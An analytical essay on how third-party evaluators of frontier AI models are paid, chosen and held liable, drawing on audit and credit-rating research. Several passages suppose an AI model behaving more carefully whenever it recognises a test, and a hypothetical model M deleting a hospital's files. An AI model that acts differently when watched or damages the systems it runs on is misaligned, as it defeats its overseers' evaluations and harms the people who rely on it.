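- They paid the auditors from a central fund. The flat fee was 45,000 rupees, compared with an average of about 24,000 under the old system and an estimated cost of about 40,000 for a proper audit of a textile plant.
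- Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings matched the repeated ones. The most accurate half got 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter got 35,000.

Under the old system, 29% of audits falsely reported that a plant's readings met the standard, often by putting them just below the limit. The new system made such false reports 80% less likely. The plants also cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, and the dirtiest plants cut it most. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement did not come from replacing bad auditors with good ones. It did not come from lawsuits either, since the experiment did not make auditors liable to people harmed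 by pollution.

The experiment can't show how much each change contributed, because the plants under the new system got all the changes at once. Duflo and colleagues do have some non-experimental evidence that the bonuses helped on their own. They also argue that the changes depend on each other. If the fee is too low, an auditor assigned at random will still skip the readings. If plants can choose their auditors, an auditor still benefits from a reputation for leniency, even with occasional rechecks. And if nobody rechecks the work, a plant can pay the auditor a little extra to change the report.

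An AI evaluation would be harder to recheck than a pollution reading, which has a right answer that a second engineer can find with the same equipment. A second evaluator could rerun E's tests on the same version of M and discover that E had skipped half of them. But if M behaves well whenever it detects a test, both evaluators could get the same wrong answer, and a bonus for agreement would reward them both. The regulator in Gujarat also regularly punished serious violations, so plants there had reason to fear an honest report, whereas the White House accord has no penalties.

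### How AI evaluators are paid now

METR gets most of its funding from donations and has a small contract with the European AI Office. It has not accepted funding from AI companies, and it refuses donations made by employees of frontier developers or at their direction. AI companies do give it "significant free tokens" for using their models. Transluce also takes no payment from OpenAI for its embedded work.

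Refusing fees removes only part of the problem, since METR still needs good relations with developers, who can withdraw free tokens as easily as a fee. Donors can also bias an evaluator, possibly in the other direction. An evaluator whose donors worry about AI catastrophes may find it easier to raise money after an alarming report than after a reassuring one.

Accenture's arrangement with Anthropic is much closer to the issuer-pays model. Anthropic announced in September 2026 that each company expected to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build capacity for embedded evaluation. Anthropic is funding the work directly because no pooled or government fund exists yet. Accenture is also a major Anthropic customer, with the largest deployment of the programming tool Claude Code, as Stanciuc reported.

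A month later, Anthropic wrote that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate and should not depend on it financially or operationally. Whether Accenture meets this test depends on what counts as dependence. Even if Anthropic's whole $1 billion went to Accenture, that would be about $200 million a year, well under 1% of Accenture's revenue. But Faculty, the Accenture business that leads the work, could depend heavily on that money, and so could the careers of the people writing the reports. As a customer, Accenture has a reason to find out whether Claude is safe, but also a reason to stay on good terms with an important supplier.

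Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, complains that the accord calls for independent assessments without defining independence or explaining how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could therefore keep the same promise with audits of very different quality. One could hire a firm that had helped design the controls it was checking. The criticism is correct, although Desai runs a company that sells AI assurance and would benefit from stricter rules.

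### What a ban on financial interests leaves out

Illinois requires a developer's auditor to be independent, and the FRONTIER Act requires verifiers to be financially independent and free of conflicts of interest. Rules like these can stop an evaluator from owning shares in the developer, but they can't treat the audit fee as a forbidden interest unless someone other than the developer pays it. Illinois leaves the hiring to the developer, and developers would typically choose and pay their verifiers under the FRONTIER Act too, as Weil (2026) points out in *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*.

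If E earns $2 million a year from each of five developers and owns no shares in any of them, it can satisfy the ban, but losing D would still cost it a fifth of its income. Supporters of licensed verifiers reply that the government could revoke the licence of a verifier that is too lenient. Weil answers that officials would need enough expertise to check the verifiers' technical judgements, and that if they had it, there would be much less reason to use private verifiers. This is slightly overstated, because repeating a sample of tests takes less expertise than designing all of them, though someone still has to pay for the repeats.

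The main alternatives take the choice of evaluator away from D.

| Arrangement | Who chooses E | Who pays E | E's reason to be accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issuer-pays | D | D | Reputation, and liability if the law allows it |
| Public board | The board | D | More assignments, if the board can measure accuracy |
| Pooled fund | The fund's administrator | Developers, through compulsory fees | Quality reviews that affect future work |
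| Compulsory insurance | D's insurer | The insurer, out of D's premium | The insurer loses money if E is wrong |

### A board that assigns the work

In May 2010, the US Senate voted to stop issuers of CDOs and similar securities from choosing the agency that gave the initial rating. Under an amendment by Senator Al Franken, a board made up mostly of investors' representatives would have assigned an agency to each security. The issuer would still have paid, but could not have asked for the agency it preferred.

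The final Dodd-Frank Act replaced this plan with section 939F, which required the SEC to study the idea and then set up an assignment system if it found one necessary or appropriate. The SEC published its study in December 2012 and held a public discussion the following year, but it never created the system. In 2013, Duflo and colleagues wrote that they knew of no enacted reform anywhere that had fundamentally changed third-party auditors' incentives.

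If a board chose the evaluator, the developer would no longer benefit from picking a lenient one. The developer could still commission other reports, so anyone relying on a report would need to know whether the board had chosen its evaluator.

The main objection is that although guaranteed work gives an evaluator less reason to please D, this does not give it a new reason to be accurate. *Getting Rid of Issuer Pay Will Not Improve Credit Ratings* (Lucas, 2023) argues that critics are wrong to assume that ratings would become more accurate without the incentive to inflate them. The board could give more work to the evaluators with the best records, but it would need a way to measure those records. Credit ratings can be checked against thousands of bonds that default or get repaid, whereas an AI evaluator might work for years before a disaster showed whether its favourable reports had been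 sound. A simple lottery could also assign a biosecurity laboratory to test for scheming, so the board would have to match evaluators to risks, and for some risks only one or two might qualify.

### A fund that every developer pays into

Kalkar and colleagues would also take away D's control over payment. Developers would pay compulsory fees into a fund, on a sliding scale based on how much work their models needed. An administrator, governed separately from the body that licenses verifiers, would choose among evaluators' bids, looking first at expertise and technical quality and only then at price. D could object that E had a documented conflict of interest or lacked a qualification, but could not pick a friendlier evaluator.

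E would be paid as it completed each stage of the work, whatever it found. The administrator would not need to see the findings. The fund would also keep a reserve for repeating tests, and neither the developers nor the original evaluator could block a repeat. The proposal therefore includes three of the four changes made in Gujarat, with competitive selection or rotation in place of a pure lottery. It has no bonus for accuracy, but quality reviews would affect which evaluators got work later.

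Kalkar and colleagues draw on several existing arrangements. American drug companies have paid fees towards the government's review of their products since 1992. Public companies pay for the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which supervises their auditors, but they still hire the auditors themselves. The arrangement is therefore a precedent for collecting money from companies, but not for taking away their choice of auditor. Meta set up a trust with an initial $130 million for the Oversight Board that reviews its decisions on users' posts, but the board still relies on Meta to add more. A voluntary fund for AI evaluators would have the same weakness, because a developer that disliked the reports could stop contributing.

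The biggest obstacle is that almost nothing the plan needs exists yet. It requires a law to compel payment, a licensing body, a fund administrator, and organisations to certify individual evaluators and check their methods. Kalkar and colleagues acknowledge that many of these bodies have yet to be created or given the necessary powers, but companies under the accord are due to hire auditors by 31 December. A single administrator would also have great power over evaluators, because any evaluator that fell out of favour would have nobody else to work for. The proposed selection committee, with fixed terms and conflict-of-interest rules, would reduce that danger but not remove it.

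Developers could start a smaller version without waiting for Congress. At E's price, $200 million a year would pay for 100 evaluations. If Anthropic committed that amount to an independent trust each year for five years and let the trust choose the evaluators, it could no longer reward a lenient one. It would also have to guarantee the evaluators access, since it could otherwise pressure them by threatening to withhold it.

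### Making the developer buy insurance

Weil would have the government require developers to carry liability insurance and leave verification to the insurers, who could do it themselves or hire a third-party evaluator. The government would set the minimum coverage and check that insurers could pay claims, but would not have to judge which models were safe.

An insurer has a direct interest in accuracy. Suppose E tells D's insurer that M has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing a $1.2 billion loss for which D is liable. The insurer expects to pay out $1.2 million a year on average. If the true chance is 1 in 100, it should expect to pay $12 million, so trusting E's estimate costs it $10.8 million a year. It would gladly spend another $2 million on a better test. It also has a reason to avoid false alarms, because it would lose D's business if E exaggerated the risk and made the premium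 too high.

Weil's historical example is Underwriters' Laboratories, the testing organisation in the *Hempstead* case. It began in 1894 with the backing of fire insurers, who lost money when faulty electrical equipment burned buildings down. Manufacturers now pay for its tests. Weil thinks this still works because the people who buy an appliance are usually the ones it might hurt, so they want a reliable mark. A rogue AI model, by contrast, could attack a company that had never bought it.

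Weil acknowledges that the main objection concerns the largest disasters. An insurer with $5 billion can't lose more than $5 billion, so it has no financial reason to care whether a catastrophe would cost $10 billion or $10 trillion. Weil would therefore make insurers disclose their risk assessments, hold them responsible for false ones, and keep public oversight of extreme risks. Developers could also share the cost of a disaster that any one of them caused, as American nuclear operators do. Weil adds that many precautions against ordinary losses, such as better containment during testing, also make a catastrophe less likely.

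Competition could cause trouble well below that level. D would choose its insurer, and the one that believed E's 1 in 1,000 estimate could offer the lowest premium. If the true chance were 1 in 100, that insurer would still have about a 90% chance of going ten years without a claim. Its managers might have left before anyone discovered the mistake. Regulators would have to ensure that insurers kept enough capital for rare losses, which requires estimating how likely those losses are. The government would therefore need more expertise than Weil suggests.

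An insurer's incentive to check a developer also depends on how much liability the developer faces. If D's contract with H limits D's liability to $10 million, D's insurer could lose at most $10 million over H's servers, not $1.2 billion. P never agreed to that limit, so the insurer would still face claims from injured patients. A law that shielded certified developers from liability would give insurers less reason to check them. Under the FRONTIER Act's immunity for verifiers, an insurer that relied on a licensed verifier's careless report and then paid for a catastrophe might be unable to recover any of the money from that verifier.

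## How liability affects the rigour of evaluations

An insurer that misjudges a model loses its own money. Liability can put an evaluator in a similar position by making it pay for losses that better testing would have prevented. Whether this leads the evaluator to test more depends on how much a court could collect from it and whether it has a cheaper way to avoid the risk.

### What one more round of testing is worth

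Suppose E could spend another $1 million on testing M, and that this would cut the risk of a false pass leading to H's $1.2 billion loss from 2% to 1%. On average, the extra testing would prevent $12 million of losses, so it is well worth the money. But E compares the $1 million with the reduction in what it expects to pay in damages, and it can't pay more than its assets and insurance together. The testing saves E $50,000 if these total $5 million, $2 million if they total $200 million, and nothing if E is immune from liability.

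Let c be the cost of the testing, Δp the reduction in risk, L the loss and A the most that a court could collect from E. Society gains if Δp × L > c, but E gains only if Δp × min(L, A) > c. In this example, the testing pays for itself only if E has at least $100 million to lose. Economists call a defendant that can't pay for the harm it causes "judgment-proof", and most nonprofit evaluators would be judgment-proof against a claim like H's.

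The $100 million figure assumes that H would win every case in which the extra testing would have caught the fault. If H won only a quarter of those cases, E would need to have $400 million at stake. Doubts about causation could also work in H's favour. If a court couldn't tell which false passes the testing would have caught, and made a careless E pay for all of them, skipping the testing would expose E to the full 2% risk, and $50 million would be enough.

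The pressure must come mainly from H and P, because D has little reason to sue over a false pass that helped it sell M. Langenbucher notes that outsiders may be more willing to sue than a client, which might prefer not to sue its accomplice.

Reputation gives E another reason to test more. If a false pass would cost E $10 million of future work, the extra testing is worth another $100,000 to it, which is still far too little to justify the testing. Langenbucher points out that a new evaluator has no reputation to lose yet, and might attract clients by being lenient. Established audit firms do have reputations, but they may also sell consulting to the companies they audit.

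Liability gives evaluators the least incentive to test where testing matters most, because an evaluator can't lose more than its assets. For example, if $1 million of testing would cut the probability of a $100 billion catastrophe from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2,000, it would prevent $50 million of losses on average. But it would save an evaluator with $200 million in assets only $100,000 on average, a tenth of what the testing costs.

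### Too strict or too lenient

More liability can also lead to the opposite error, a false alarm. Suppose E has finished testing M and the results are ambiguous. If E passes M and M turns out to be dangerous, E loses everything it has. If E fails M, it loses D's next $2 million commission. Suppose also that keeping a safe M off the wards would cost hospitals and patients $300 million in lost benefits.

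If E counts the losses to everyone, it should fail M when the chance that M is dangerous is above 20%. At 20%, the expected loss from passing M (20% of $1.2 billion) equals the expected loss from failing it (80% of $300 million). But suppose E considers only its own money. With $200 million, it will fail M whenever the chance is above 1%. With $5 million, it will fail M only when the chance is above 40%. The same rule therefore makes a rich evaluator too strict and a poor one too lenient.

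A negligence rule solves the rich evaluator's problem in theory, because E owes nothing if it tested carefully and reported honestly. But a jury would already know that M had wiped a hospital's systems when it heard how E had tested M. That knowledge may make a reasonable decision look careless, so E would still have some reason to be too cautious.

False alarms are also hard to discover. If H cancels its contract after an unfavourable report, M never runs on H's servers, and nobody learns whether it would have deleted anything. D can sue over the report, but would probably have to prove actual malice.

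E can also avoid liability without calling M unsafe. It could write that M "may not suit every clinical environment", which is hard to prove false but doesn't help a hospital, or it could turn the work down. Brundage and colleagues warn that auditors usually have much less money than developers or insurers and may face liability out of proportion to their fees. Auditors might then reasonably decline to assess the riskiest systems, which most need assessment. In 2010 the rating agencies refused to let issuers name them, which shows that a whole industry can refuse at once.

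Higher fees can also drive away careful developers. Suppose evaluator E has $200 million and must pay out all of it after a false pass, even if E wasn't at fault. The risk of a false pass is 0.5% with a careful developer and 3.5% with a careless one, so E expects to pay $1 million for the first and $7 million for the second. If E can't tell them apart and sees equal numbers of both, it must add $4 million to every fee. The careful developer overpays by $3 million and may decide to do without an evaluation. Langenbucher describes this problem, known as adverse selection, as a standard objection to making auditors liable without fault.

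### Harsher ratings after Dodd-Frank

The best-known evidence that liability leads to false alarms comes from credit rating agencies. Dimitrov, Palia and Tang (2015), in *Impact of the Dodd-Frank Act on Credit Ratings*, examined 26,625 rating announcements for the bonds of non-financial American companies from January 2006 to May 2012. They tested whether the threat of penalties made agencies more accurate, by leading them to research borrowers more carefully, or made them lower their ratings regardless of what they knew. Agencies might lower ratings in this way because investors and regulators complain about ratings that are too high and hardly ever about ratings that are too low.

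The results fitted the second prediction. For companies with similar finances, the odds of a junk rating were 1.19 times as high after the Act as before it. The odds of a "false warning", meaning a junk rating on a bond that did not default within a year, were 1.84 times as high. Investors also seemed to take downgrades less seriously. Bond prices fell by an average of 1.02% around a downgrade before the Act and by 0.65% after it. The reaction to upgrades did not change significantly.

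The effect was much larger in industries where Fitch had a small market share. In those industries, the odds of a false warning from Moody's or S&P rose by a factor of about 8, compared with 1.35 elsewhere. Dimitrov and colleagues explain this with Becker and Milbourn's idea that an agency guards its reputation more carefully when it has fewer competitors. If that is right, an AI evaluator with few rivals would be less tempted to please developers but more tempted to protect itself with false alarms.

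However, the study could hardly have detected the benefit Congress wanted. No bond in the sample defaulted within a year of an investment-grade rating, so there were no false passes for the Act to prevent. The study counted only false alarms, which it defined as junk-rated bonds that did not default within a year. But a junk rating means that a bond is more likely to default than a better-rated one, not that it will default within a year. Dimitrov and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is strict, but they got similar results when they allowed two years.

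The increase in false warnings also appears only after statistical adjustment. The unadjusted share of ratings that were false warnings fell from 44.8% before the Act to 39.2% after it, because companies' finances were recovering from the crisis. The finding therefore depends on whether the adjustment removed the effects of the recovery. Dimitrov and colleagues added controls for the economy and the stock market, and the results held. They also found that ratings became harsher after the 2001 recession, but not especially where Fitch was weak, and that the stock market's reaction to downgrades did not change significantly. These checks make the recovery a less likely explanation but do not rule it out.

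Even if the Act did make ratings harsher, the threat of lawsuits may not have been the reason. Investors hardly used the Act's easier pleading rule, and the agencies avoided liability under section 11 by refusing consent. The Act also let the SEC suspend an agency's registration for a class of securities if its ratings were inaccurate. The agencies may have worried more about losing that business than about being sued by investors.

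*The Financial Crisis and Corporate Credit Ratings* (deHaan, 2016), however, found no decline in the performance of corporate ratings during or after the crisis, and most of its tests showed an improvement afterwards. deHaan thinks the agencies may have responded well to public criticism and pressure from regulators. Both studies could be right, because an agency could become better at telling strong borrowers from weak ones while grading all of them more harshly.

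Arthur and Rabarison (2021) studied the effects of harsher ratings in *Unintended Consequences of the Dodd-Frank Act on Credit Rating Risk*. They found that after the Act, companies with low ratings borrowed and invested significantly less than similar unrated companies, apparently because they feared another downgrade. Developers might likewise delay releasing useful models if they expected evaluators to fail any doubtful model.

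*The Game Changer* (2021) found a possible benefit. When S&P and Moody's disagreed about whether a bond was junk, a third rating, usually from Fitch, could decide its status. After the Act, companies near the boundary were less likely to seek a third rating, and third ratings had much less effect on the interest they paid. The study interprets this as a curb on companies' strategic use of extra ratings. But it attributes the change to how regulations use ratings, so it provides little evidence about liability.

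These results are only a limited warning about AI evaluation, because Dimitrov and colleagues say their findings may not apply to complex securities like those that failed in 2008. A novel AI model is probably more like one of those securities than an ordinary corporate bond, since there are few earlier cases to compare it with and the developer knows far more than the buyer.

### Auditors under stricter liability

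Research on auditors provides more support for liability. When a company first sells shares to the public, its auditor must prove that it took reasonable care if sued under section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933. For the annual audits that follow, investors must usually prove that the auditor acted intentionally or recklessly. The same auditor may therefore face both standards for the same client within a couple of years.

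Venkataraman, Weber and Willenborg (2008), in *Litigation Risk, Audit Quality, and Audit Fees*, used this difference. They measured accruals, the part of reported profit that the company has not yet received or paid in cash. Managers can often exaggerate profits through optimistic accruals, and a company about to sell shares has an obvious reason to try. But audited accruals were negative before the sale and lower than after it. The study found little evidence that auditors had let companies inflate their profits to raise the share price.

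Auditors also charged more for the work before the sale. Some of the difference reflected extra duties, but a substantial part was associated with the auditor's exposure to liability under the 1933 Act. Venkataraman and colleagues conclude that stricter liability is associated with both better audits and higher fees, as E's model would predict for auditors with a lot to lose.

Low accruals are a sign of caution but not necessarily of accuracy, because an auditor who forced a healthy company to understate its profits would score well on this measure. Companies also change after selling shares, so liability may not explain the whole difference.

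The threat of liability seems to influence auditors even when lawsuits are rare. Between 2000 and 2019, investors brought 261 suits under the Securities Act over initial public offerings in the United States. Only 16 named the auditor, and only nine accounting firms made identified payments towards settlements. Partners in a large audit firm evidently worry about an unlikely but potentially huge claim, whereas an evaluator with $5 million has much less to lose from one.

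### Fewer warnings after liability fell

Auditors must also warn investors, in a going-concern opinion, if they have substantial doubt that a company will survive the next year. Omitting this warning before a bankruptcy is much like a false pass, so several researchers have examined what happened to these warnings when auditors' liability fell.

The Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995 also protected auditors. It set a demanding pleading rule, which Congress later relaxed for rating agencies, and usually limited an auditor's payment to its own share of the blame.

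*Research Summary 18* (Geiger, 2001) describes a study of 383 public companies that filed for bankruptcy between 1991 and 1998. After the law passed, auditors were less likely to have given a warning in the last audit before bankruptcy, allowing for the company's size and financial condition. Auditors gave fewer warnings to bankrupt companies with only mild signs of trouble, where they had more discretion. One would expect liability to matter in these cases, since an auditor can hardly miss a company that has stopped paying its debts. AI evaluators also exercise discretion in most of their work.

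*Auditor decision-making in different litigation environments* (Geiger, Raghunandan and Rama, 2006) extended this to 694 bankruptcies between 1991 and 2001. The fall in warnings was especially large among the six biggest audit firms. The problem of limited assets would predict this, because a firm that could have paid a large judgment gains more from a law that makes one less likely. Plaintiffs may also have preferred to sue the big firms because they could pay.

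Studies of bankrupt companies can't show whether auditors used to give too many warnings to healthy ones. Geiger and Raghunandan (2002), in *Going-concern opinions in the "New" legal environment*, looked at 1,871 financially stressed companies, whether or not they later went bankrupt. Auditors were less likely to give a warning in 1996–97 than in 1992–93, and less likely again in 1999–2000. The second fall came well after the law changed, and might reflect auditors slowly realising how safe they were from liability, or the optimism of the stock market boom.

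State courts and legislatures provide a better test because they changed the rules at different times. California restricted auditors' liability to third parties in 1992, and New Jersey did so in 1995. *State Liability Regimes within the United States and Auditor Reporting* (2013, revised 2016) compared auditors' clients in those states with companies elsewhere over the same period. Auditors in California and New Jersey became significantly less likely to issue a warning relative to those in other states, which a national boom can't easily explain. The study also found that auditors were generally more likely to warn about distressed clients in states where third parties could sue more easily. This evidence is the closest to H's case because it concerns negligence claims by people who did not hire the auditor.

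More warnings can mean more false alarms. *Are going-concern issues disclosed in audit reports associated with subsequent bankruptcy?* followed 2,921 companies that received their first going-concern warning between 1999 and 2015, and only 16.8% entered bankruptcy within a year. By the strict definition used for ratings, the other 83.2% were false alarms. An auditor can reasonably doubt that a company will survive without expecting it to fail, but lenders may still react badly to the warning. If liability led auditors to issue 100 more warnings and the same rate held, investors would be warned of about 17 bankruptcies and alarmed about 83 companies that did not enter bankruptcy within a year.

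Good supervision can partly substitute for liability. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) has inspected American auditors since the early 2000s. Chen, Moul and Reffett (2025), in *Do PCAOB Inspections Change the Effect of Litigation Risk on Audit Quality?*, found that the risk of lawsuits and the risk of criticism by these inspectors were each associated with better audits, but that the risk of lawsuits mattered less when pressure from the inspectors was greater. Auditors in Gujarat became more truthful once someone rechecked their readings, even though they faced no new liability. AI evaluators have no comparable inspector yet, so removing their liability would take away more of the pressure to be rigorous than it would for accountants.

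### Rare failures and unsettled methods

Accountants find out fairly quickly whether a client survives, but an AI evaluator may not learn for years whether its work was good. If each model had a 1% chance of causing a disaster, an evaluator that assessed 50 models would have a 61% chance of seeing no disasters. The auditing studies suggest that liability would make evaluators more willing to report bad news, but they don't show how large the effect would be for harms this rare.

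AI evaluators also have fewer agreed methods than auditors. Langenbucher contrasts the settled accounting term "going concern" with "fairness" and "explainability", whose meanings AI researchers and lawyers still dispute. An auditor can often predict what a court will consider careless. An evaluator that can't predict this might run useless tests just to have a record of them, or give more warnings than its results justify.

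Counting deleted files is easier than judging fairness, so the evidence from auditors applies best to basic mistakes, such as testing the wrong version of the model, and least well to predictions about catastrophes that have never happened.

### Rules between full liability and immunity

Legislators could try to keep the incentive to test while reducing the incentive to raise false alarms. Suppose E has $200 million in assets and no insurance, and H can prove that E owed H a duty and that E's report caused the whole $1.2 billion loss. The table shows what E would pay under each of six rules if its false pass came from bad luck, a small mistake, a serious mistake or a lie.

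| Rule | E was careful but wrong | E miscounted one result | E skipped half its tests | E hid M's deletions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary negligence | Nothing | $200 million | $200 million | $200 million |
| Gross negligence | Nothing | Nothing | Probably $200 million | $200 million |
| Negligence with a $50 million cap, lifted for gross negligence and fraud | Nothing | $50 million | Probably $200 million | $200 million |
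| Liability without fault, capped at $20 million except for fraud | $20 million | $20 million | $20 million | $200 million |
| Protection for following a set method | Nothing, if E followed it | Depends on whether the method required a recount | $200 million, if the method required the tests | $200 million |
| The FRONTIER Act's immunity, if it applies | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |

A gross negligence rule, like the one in the EU's Article 35a for rating agencies, protects E from being ruined by a careless mistake. It suits a young field in which competent people disagree about methods. But if a court would consider skipping the extra $1 million of testing merely careless, E has no financial reason to do the testing. E could aim to be just careful enough to avoid a finding of gross negligence, and without settled standards nobody could say in advance how careful that is.

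German law caps what auditors owe their clients, except in cases of gross negligence. Germany raised the caps and added this exception after the payments company Wirecard collapsed in an accounting scandal. Langenbucher notes that the reform did not give investors a new right to sue. A similar rule for AI evaluators would need to include H and P.

### How high should a cap be?

Some American scholars have proposed making gatekeepers, such as auditors and underwriters, pay for their clients' false statements up to a limit, even if the gatekeepers were careful. Frank Partnoy, a signatory of the request that the SEC withdraw its relief for bond issuers, would let a gatekeeper limit its liability to a stated percentage of what the client owes. John Coffee, another law professor, criticised Partnoy's plan and suggested a cap based on a multiple of the fees the client pays the gatekeeper.

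Suppose D owes H the full $1.2 billion. If E had agreed to bear 5% of that under Partnoy's plan, it would owe $60 million. The extra testing would save E $600,000 but cost $1 million, so E would not do it. At 10%, E would owe $120 million and the testing would save it $1.2 million, so E would test. Under a cap of ten times the fee, E would owe at most $20 million and the testing would save it only $200,000, so E would not test.

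Fees are a poor basis for a cap in AI evaluation because they are small compared with the possible damage. In this example, the cap would have to be $100 million, or 50 times E's fee, to make the extra testing worthwhile. Even the $50 million cap that Congress could add to the FRONTIER Act would be too low, unless skipping the testing counted as gross negligence and removed the cap.

However, a high cap without a fault requirement brings back the false alarms. With a $100 million cap, E would fail M whenever the chance of danger was above 2%. The cap would have to be $10 million for E to choose the sensible threshold of 20%, but the extra testing would then save E only $100,000. No single cap gives E good reason both to test enough and to judge the results fairly.

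A negligence rule can separate the two if courts focus on the work behind the report. E would face heavy liability for skipping planned tests or ignoring the logs, but none for an honest conclusion that a reasonable evaluator could have drawn from the results. H would still have a remedy for carelessness, and E would gain nothing by failing M as a precaution. Courts would sometimes misjudge whether an evaluator had been careless or had reached a reasonable conclusion, but capped liability without fault treats both cases alike.

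Liability without fault would spare courts from deciding how much testing is enough, and claimants from having to find out what the evaluator had left undone. But Langenbucher argues that it fits AI evaluators badly. Evaluators often see only part of a system, so the developer can usually prevent the harm more cheaply. The public may also read a narrow certificate as approval of the whole product.

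Langenbucher's objection that AI standards are too unsettled is weaker. Unsettled standards make negligence hard to judge, but under liability without fault a court would not need to ask whether E met them. It would still have to decide whether the report was wrong, which is easy for a count of deleted files and hard for a finding of fairness. Instead of stricter liability, Langenbucher recommends accreditation, independence rules, and publication of evaluators' general testing methods.

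### Protection for following a set method

The safe harbours that Brundage and colleagues recommend would protect only auditors that disclose their rules of engagement, report vulnerabilities responsibly and do not misuse sensitive information. In a dispute, an auditor would have to show that it had met these conditions, so an auditor that had wiped its test logs would probably lose.

Their only example of a lawsuit that might frighten auditors is one by a company whose products or share price suffered after an honest unfavourable audit. That would be a suit by D, not H, although their worry about liability out of proportion to fees applies to both. They also warn that giving developers a broad shield in return for a shallow audit would give companies "something for nothing". They think the case for shielding developers is strongest when users deliberately misuse a model in ways that best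 practice could not have prevented, but nobody misused M.

If a published method requires 50 tests and E runs them all carefully, a safe harbour gives E a certainty of protection that an ordinary negligence rule can't. But E has no financial reason to add a 51st test, even if its staff suspect that the first 50 miss something. D could also train M to do well on the published tests. To reduce these problems, a law could deny protection to an evaluator that knew of a serious reason to distrust the method. For example, if E saw M become more careful whenever it recognised a test, E would have to investigate or report this to keep its protection.

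Someone would also have to keep the method up to date. Brundage and colleagues propose a nonprofit overseer, modelled on the accounting oversight board, whose standards the government would approve. It could fine auditors or withdraw their accreditation. It could also have another auditor repeat an audit with the same access, which would reveal skipped tests before any disaster.

The threat of losing the safe harbour would still do little to deter an evaluator with only $5 million from skipping required tests. Even if it then had to pay for every false pass, skipping $1 million of testing would add at most 2% of $5 million, or $100,000, to its expected costs. The threat of losing its accreditation would probably influence it more.

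### Insurance for the evaluator

Compulsory insurance is the most direct way to deal with an evaluator's limited assets. Suppose a law requires E to carry $200 million of cover. Ignoring the insurer's costs and profit, a fair premium would be $4 million if the risk of a false pass is 2%, and $2 million if it is 1%. E could therefore spend $1 million on extra testing to reduce the risk from 2% to 1% and save $2 million on its premium.

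This works only if the insurer can tell how well E tests. If the insurer charges every evaluator $4 million, E has no reason to do the extra testing, and E can rely on the insurer to pay H. Making E pay the first $5 million of any claim would give it only the same weak $50,000 incentive as before. The insurer would do better to inspect E's test logs, hire a second evaluator to repeat some of the tests, and raise the premium if E had skipped any tests.

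E's $2 million fee would no longer cover its costs. The extra testing and the lower premium add $3 million, which would bring the fee to $5 million if D paid for all of it. D could afford that, since it is less than 2% of its $300 million contract with H. One reason to limit the requirement to evaluators that developers pay or governments license is that a university laboratory that publishes unpaid tests could not afford such costs.

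Insurers may not cover harm from AI. Brundage and colleagues report that some have begun to exclude it, while others sell special policies for it. They want governments to decide quickly on insurers' requests for exclusions, and to require developers that sell to the government to have explicit cover for AI risks. They expect insurance to work better for the everyday use of AI systems than for the most uncertain risks of developing frontier models. On that view, an insurer could more easily cover damage to a hospital's servers than an unprecedented catastrophe.

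Evaluators could also make the same mistake at once. If ten insured evaluators relied on the same test for file deletion and it missed a type of failure, ten models might fail in the same month. An insurer that had collected $2 million from each evaluator would have $20 million in premiums to cover $2 billion in claims. It would need a large reserve or other insurers to share the risk, and would charge higher premiums to cover the expense.

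Insurance policies usually exclude deliberate wrongdoing. If E had $5 million of its own and hid M's deletions, H might therefore collect only $5 million, although it could have collected the full $200 million of cover if E had been careless. A law could require the insurer to pay H first and then recover what it can from E.
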